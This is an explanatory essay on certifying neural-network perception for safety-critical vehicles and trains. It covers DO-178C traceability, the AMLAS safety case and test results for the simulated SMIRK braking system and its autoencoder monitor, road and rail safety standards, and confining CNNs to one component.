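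Suppose a hand-written routine must brake when an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance. The engineers calculate this distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration, and they set a to 7 m/s². At 20 m/s the distance is 28.6 metres, so they test that the routine brakes for an obstacle at 28 metres and does not brake for one at 29 metres. An inspector can look up the brake measurements used to choose the value of a. If all of them come from dry roads, the inspector has found a fault without running the program, so the recorded reason for a design is itself evidence.

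*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) mentions a DO-178C criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in the software's logic can change a decision on its own. If a car brakes when an obstacle is near and getting nearer, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

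DO-178 has five levels, A to E, based on how serious a software failure would be, according to *DEM* (2024), a paper on certifying network outputs in aerospace. *Bounding the Black Box* claims that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, as its designers had specified. Traceability can show that a program meets its requirements, but the requirements may still be wrong.

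### Where the chain breaks

An engineer can trace the requirement "detect pedestrians" to the decision to use a CNN, and then to the program that runs it. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that no low-level design connects the weights to the requirement. If an inspector asks why a weight is 0.03, the only available answer is that training arrived at this value while reducing the loss. The reason the network has 50 layers may be that an earlier network with 50 layers scored well.

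*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also objects, less convincingly, that networks are not deterministic, so repeating a test can't verify their behaviour. A trained classifier with fixed weights gives the same output for the same image, apart from rounding differences between processors. The inspector's difficulty is with untested images, because neither the requirement nor the weights show how the network will classify them.

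Tambon and colleagues conclude that a specification must now cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code. They describe the Overarching Properties, the US Federal Aviation Administration's alternative to DO-178C. Developers have to show that the specified behaviour is the desired one, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that any part of it that the specification does not require causes no unacceptable harm. For a pedestrian classifier, the first property requires a definition of "pedestrian", and the third would require the engineer to find any shortcuts the network has learned. The approach has no checklist of criteria, and in 2021 Tambon and colleagues saw no sign of wide adoption.

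### Does the missing reason matter?

One view is that an unexplained design should not get the credit that a traced design earns. If nobody knows why a network works, nobody can list the ways it might fail, and testers will find only the failures they think to look for. Goldman and Tsotsos hold a version of this view. They oppose using any safety-critical model whose decisions nobody understands.

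The opposing position is that only the finished network's behaviour in its operational design domain matters. On this view, regulators should treat networks like drugs, which they approve based on clinical trial results even when the mechanism is unclear. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

The first position overrates the architecture. The lack of reasons for the weights is the more serious gap. Even if a theorist derived the ideal number of layers and filters for detecting pedestrians, an inspector still wouldn't know what the trained network does. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s behaved differently despite sharing an architecture.

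The worry about unknown failures is harder to dismiss. An inspector can use the braking formula to work out what the routine will do at any speed, tested or not. But for a CNN, most claims about untested images depend on how well the test images represent them.

The comparison with drugs is also weakest here. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, then by the 3/n rule it probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. That bound is useful because doctors can weigh a drug's risk against its benefit and watch for rarer effects after approval. SIL 3, by contrast, allows one failure in ten million hours. Engineers may also change a network after its trial by retraining it, whereas a drug stays the same substance.

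Behavioural tests could therefore be enough for a function with a modest safety target, especially if a driver can still brake. They are too weak on their own for the strictest targets, and knowing why a designer chose 50 layers would provide little of the missing evidence.

### The safety case for SMIRK

Developers can set out such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, is a method for building one. It lets engineers choose the type of model heuristically, using expert knowledge and past practice, as long as they record their reasons in a development log and argue that the choice suits the safety requirements.

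*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to SMIRK, an emergency-braking function that runs only in a driving simulator, and presents the whole safety case. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a CNN of the YOLO family checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks that it is physically plausible, for example that it isn't in mid-air. If the object passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

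The safety case's main claim is that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements within its operational design domain. The supporting claims are that these requirements are the right ones, that the data and training were adequate, that independent engineers tested the result, and that the detector works in the complete system. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other items as evidence.

Borg and colleagues kept the domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, in clear daylight with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

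Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or brake for something that isn't one. Either error can kill, but the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian and can do nothing if it brakes wrongly. SMIRK therefore has limits for both kinds of error. The basic limit, at least 93% correct detections within 80 metres, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked in the simulator that it was suitable, but they didn't derive it from a tolerable number of collisions.

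### Tracing requirements to data

The case partly repairs the broken chain by tracing the requirements to the data. A table links ten of the detector's twelve requirements to specific demands on the images, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and the box around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

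The simulator had eight human figures. Scripts moved each figure through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, so none of the figures in the final test had been used earlier. The engineers who ran that test had not helped develop the detector.

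The architecture has a much shorter justification. Borg and colleagues chose YOLOv5s, which has 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights, because its maker's published figures suggested the best balance of speed and accuracy. They checked that it was feasible in their own setup, then used it unmodified with its default settings. They recorded the reason for their choice, as AMLAS requires, but that reason still rests on benchmark scores.

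### Test results

The table shows the main results on the verification images, with and without the monitor.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

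The percentages in the first row are too low because the totals include images without a pedestrian. Of the images with a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector found the person in 99.9% without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows up to 1% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, while the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. Without the monitor, it makes too many false detections.

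The verification set has 208,884 images, but they show only three people in one kind of landscape. The images provide a lot of evidence about how distance and angle affect the detector, but very little about how well it would detect other people.

Borg and colleagues tested the whole SMIRK system in simulated drives, using 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects. They selected these from 2,754 combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as "child" and "far away", occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person only 20 metres ahead ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and barely slowed before the collision. SMIRK never braked for the other objects. It also passed when the scenarios were repeated with small random changes. Even if all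 50 pedestrian drives had been independent random samples, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of cases.

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so the detector has been exposed to hardly any of the bins, bushes and signposts that it might misclassify as people. All the simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. The detector is less accurate when the edge of the image cuts off part of a person. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks. Companies in the project were so worried about liability that the published case largely conceals which partner did what, which makes it less traceable.

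### The monitor and the road worker

A run-time monitor checks a network while it is in use. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It was trained on the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor rejects an image if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

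Suppose an image has four pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

```
             original               reconstruction         error
pedestrian   0.20 0.80 0.50 0.50    0.25 0.75 0.50 0.45    0.0019
cone         0.20 0.80 0.50 0.50    0.30 0.70 0.55 0.50    0.0056
```

The original values are identical only to keep the arithmetic simple. The first error is below 0.004, so the monitor accepts the image. The second is above 0.004, so the monitor rejects the image and SMIRK doesn't brake.

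Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone changed the total error too little to be detected. They then gave it only the part of the image inside the detector's bounding box. The monitor still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

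Within 80 metres on the verification images, the monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. It also increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses involved people less than 50 metres away, where there is least time to brake.

The man, a construction worker, accounts for 92% of the additional misses. Misses rose by 2,546 for him, by 203 for the child and by 13 for the woman. None of the three figures in the training data wore work clothes, which probably explains why the monitor classed him as unfamiliar. The CNN had recognised him correctly in these images, but the monitor overrode it.

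SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four simulated drives that included him, so the monitor doesn't always reject him. But once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as unfamiliar in every later frame, so a single wrong rejection can leave the braking to the driver.

This kind of monitor measures how unusual an image is, not how likely the network is to be wrong. Its value also depends on what the system does after a rejection. On a driverless train, an unfamiliar image can be a reason to stop. In SMIRK it is a reason not to brake, so the monitor prevents false alarms but makes the system miss some people. It also runs only after the CNN has reported a pedestrian, so it can't find anyone the CNN has missed. Schwalbe and colleagues used rules about heads and limbs to build a monitor for detecting missed people, but it performed only moderately better than chance.

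*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) treats run-time error detection and inherently safe design as the two broad routes to certification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that monitoring, formal proof and restrictions on the architecture each meet only some certification objectives, and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality.

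### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions. But a CNN can overlook a pedestrian even when the computer and the program are working as designed. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a car meets a new kind of road sign that requires it to stop. The car's network was never trained on similar signs, so it mislabels this one and the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also means "stop", the error does no harm. ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Tambon and colleagues criticise an early version of the standard for giving no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar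 inputs or adversarial examples. Borg and colleagues likewise note that each company must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, applies specifically to artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on the safety case. Peleska and colleagues applied it to their driverless train. Its section on autonomy required them to identify the hazards, describe the operational design domain, and show how each stage from sensor to brakes contributes to a hazard or prevents it. For the neural networks, they concluded that developers must demonstrate acceptable rates of misses and false alarms, sufficiently diverse data, and stable labels when an image changes slightly. Developers must also show that the network gives correct answers for the correct reasons, which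 current explanation methods can't reliably establish. None of these requirements asks developers to explain their choice of layers. UL 4600 also sets no numerical failure rates to match the safety integrity levels.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency released its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for software that assists people. A second edition in 2024 added systems in which people and software work as a team. The agency goes further than AMLAS on explanation by asking for evidence about a network's internal representation. Developers have to fit repeated retraining into approval processes built around fixed phases and documents. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a survey that calls this mismatch a central obstacle to using AI in aircraft.

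### Keeping the CNN in one component

Peleska and colleagues propose limiting how much of a system needs this new kind of evidence. In their freight train, neural networks only interpret sensor data. A conventional program, the kernel, decides what to do and operates the brakes. Engineers can trace and certify the kernel under existing European railway standards, and they need UL 4600 only for perception.

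If the detector reports an obstacle far ahead, the kernel slows the train in case the obstacle moves away, and stops the train if it doesn't. If the obstacle is too close for the normal brakes, the kernel applies the emergency brakes. When two channels estimate different distances, the kernel receives the shorter one. When they contradict each other for too long about whether there is an obstacle, the kernel receives a failure signal and switches to a restricted mode, remote control or manual driving. The signalling system keeps other trains off the track, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects.

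Approval is much easier when the unexplained part has one narrow task with a clear output. But even a certified kernel will drive the train into a car on a level crossing if the detector wrongly reports a clear track. The safety argument therefore depends on the calculation that combines six channels, and on those channels failing independently.

Peleska and colleagues call their evaluation a thought experiment, and it has gaps. They list undetected faults in the train as one of five hazards, but leave out the component that should detect them because they don't know how to specify what an experienced driver notices. They also assign the obstacle detector to SIL 4 in the architecture, but their calculation uses the SIL 3 limit, which is ten times less strict. Their estimated hazard rate would meet either limit if the channels were independent.

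On this basis they consider low-speed freight trains and metros certifiable. They still rule out driverless high-speed passenger trains, whatever the control system, for lack of evidence above 120 km/h. Longer braking distances also make detection harder. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², a train needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h and about 3.5 kilometres from 300 km/h, so the detector would have to recognise a person on the track from more than six times as far away.
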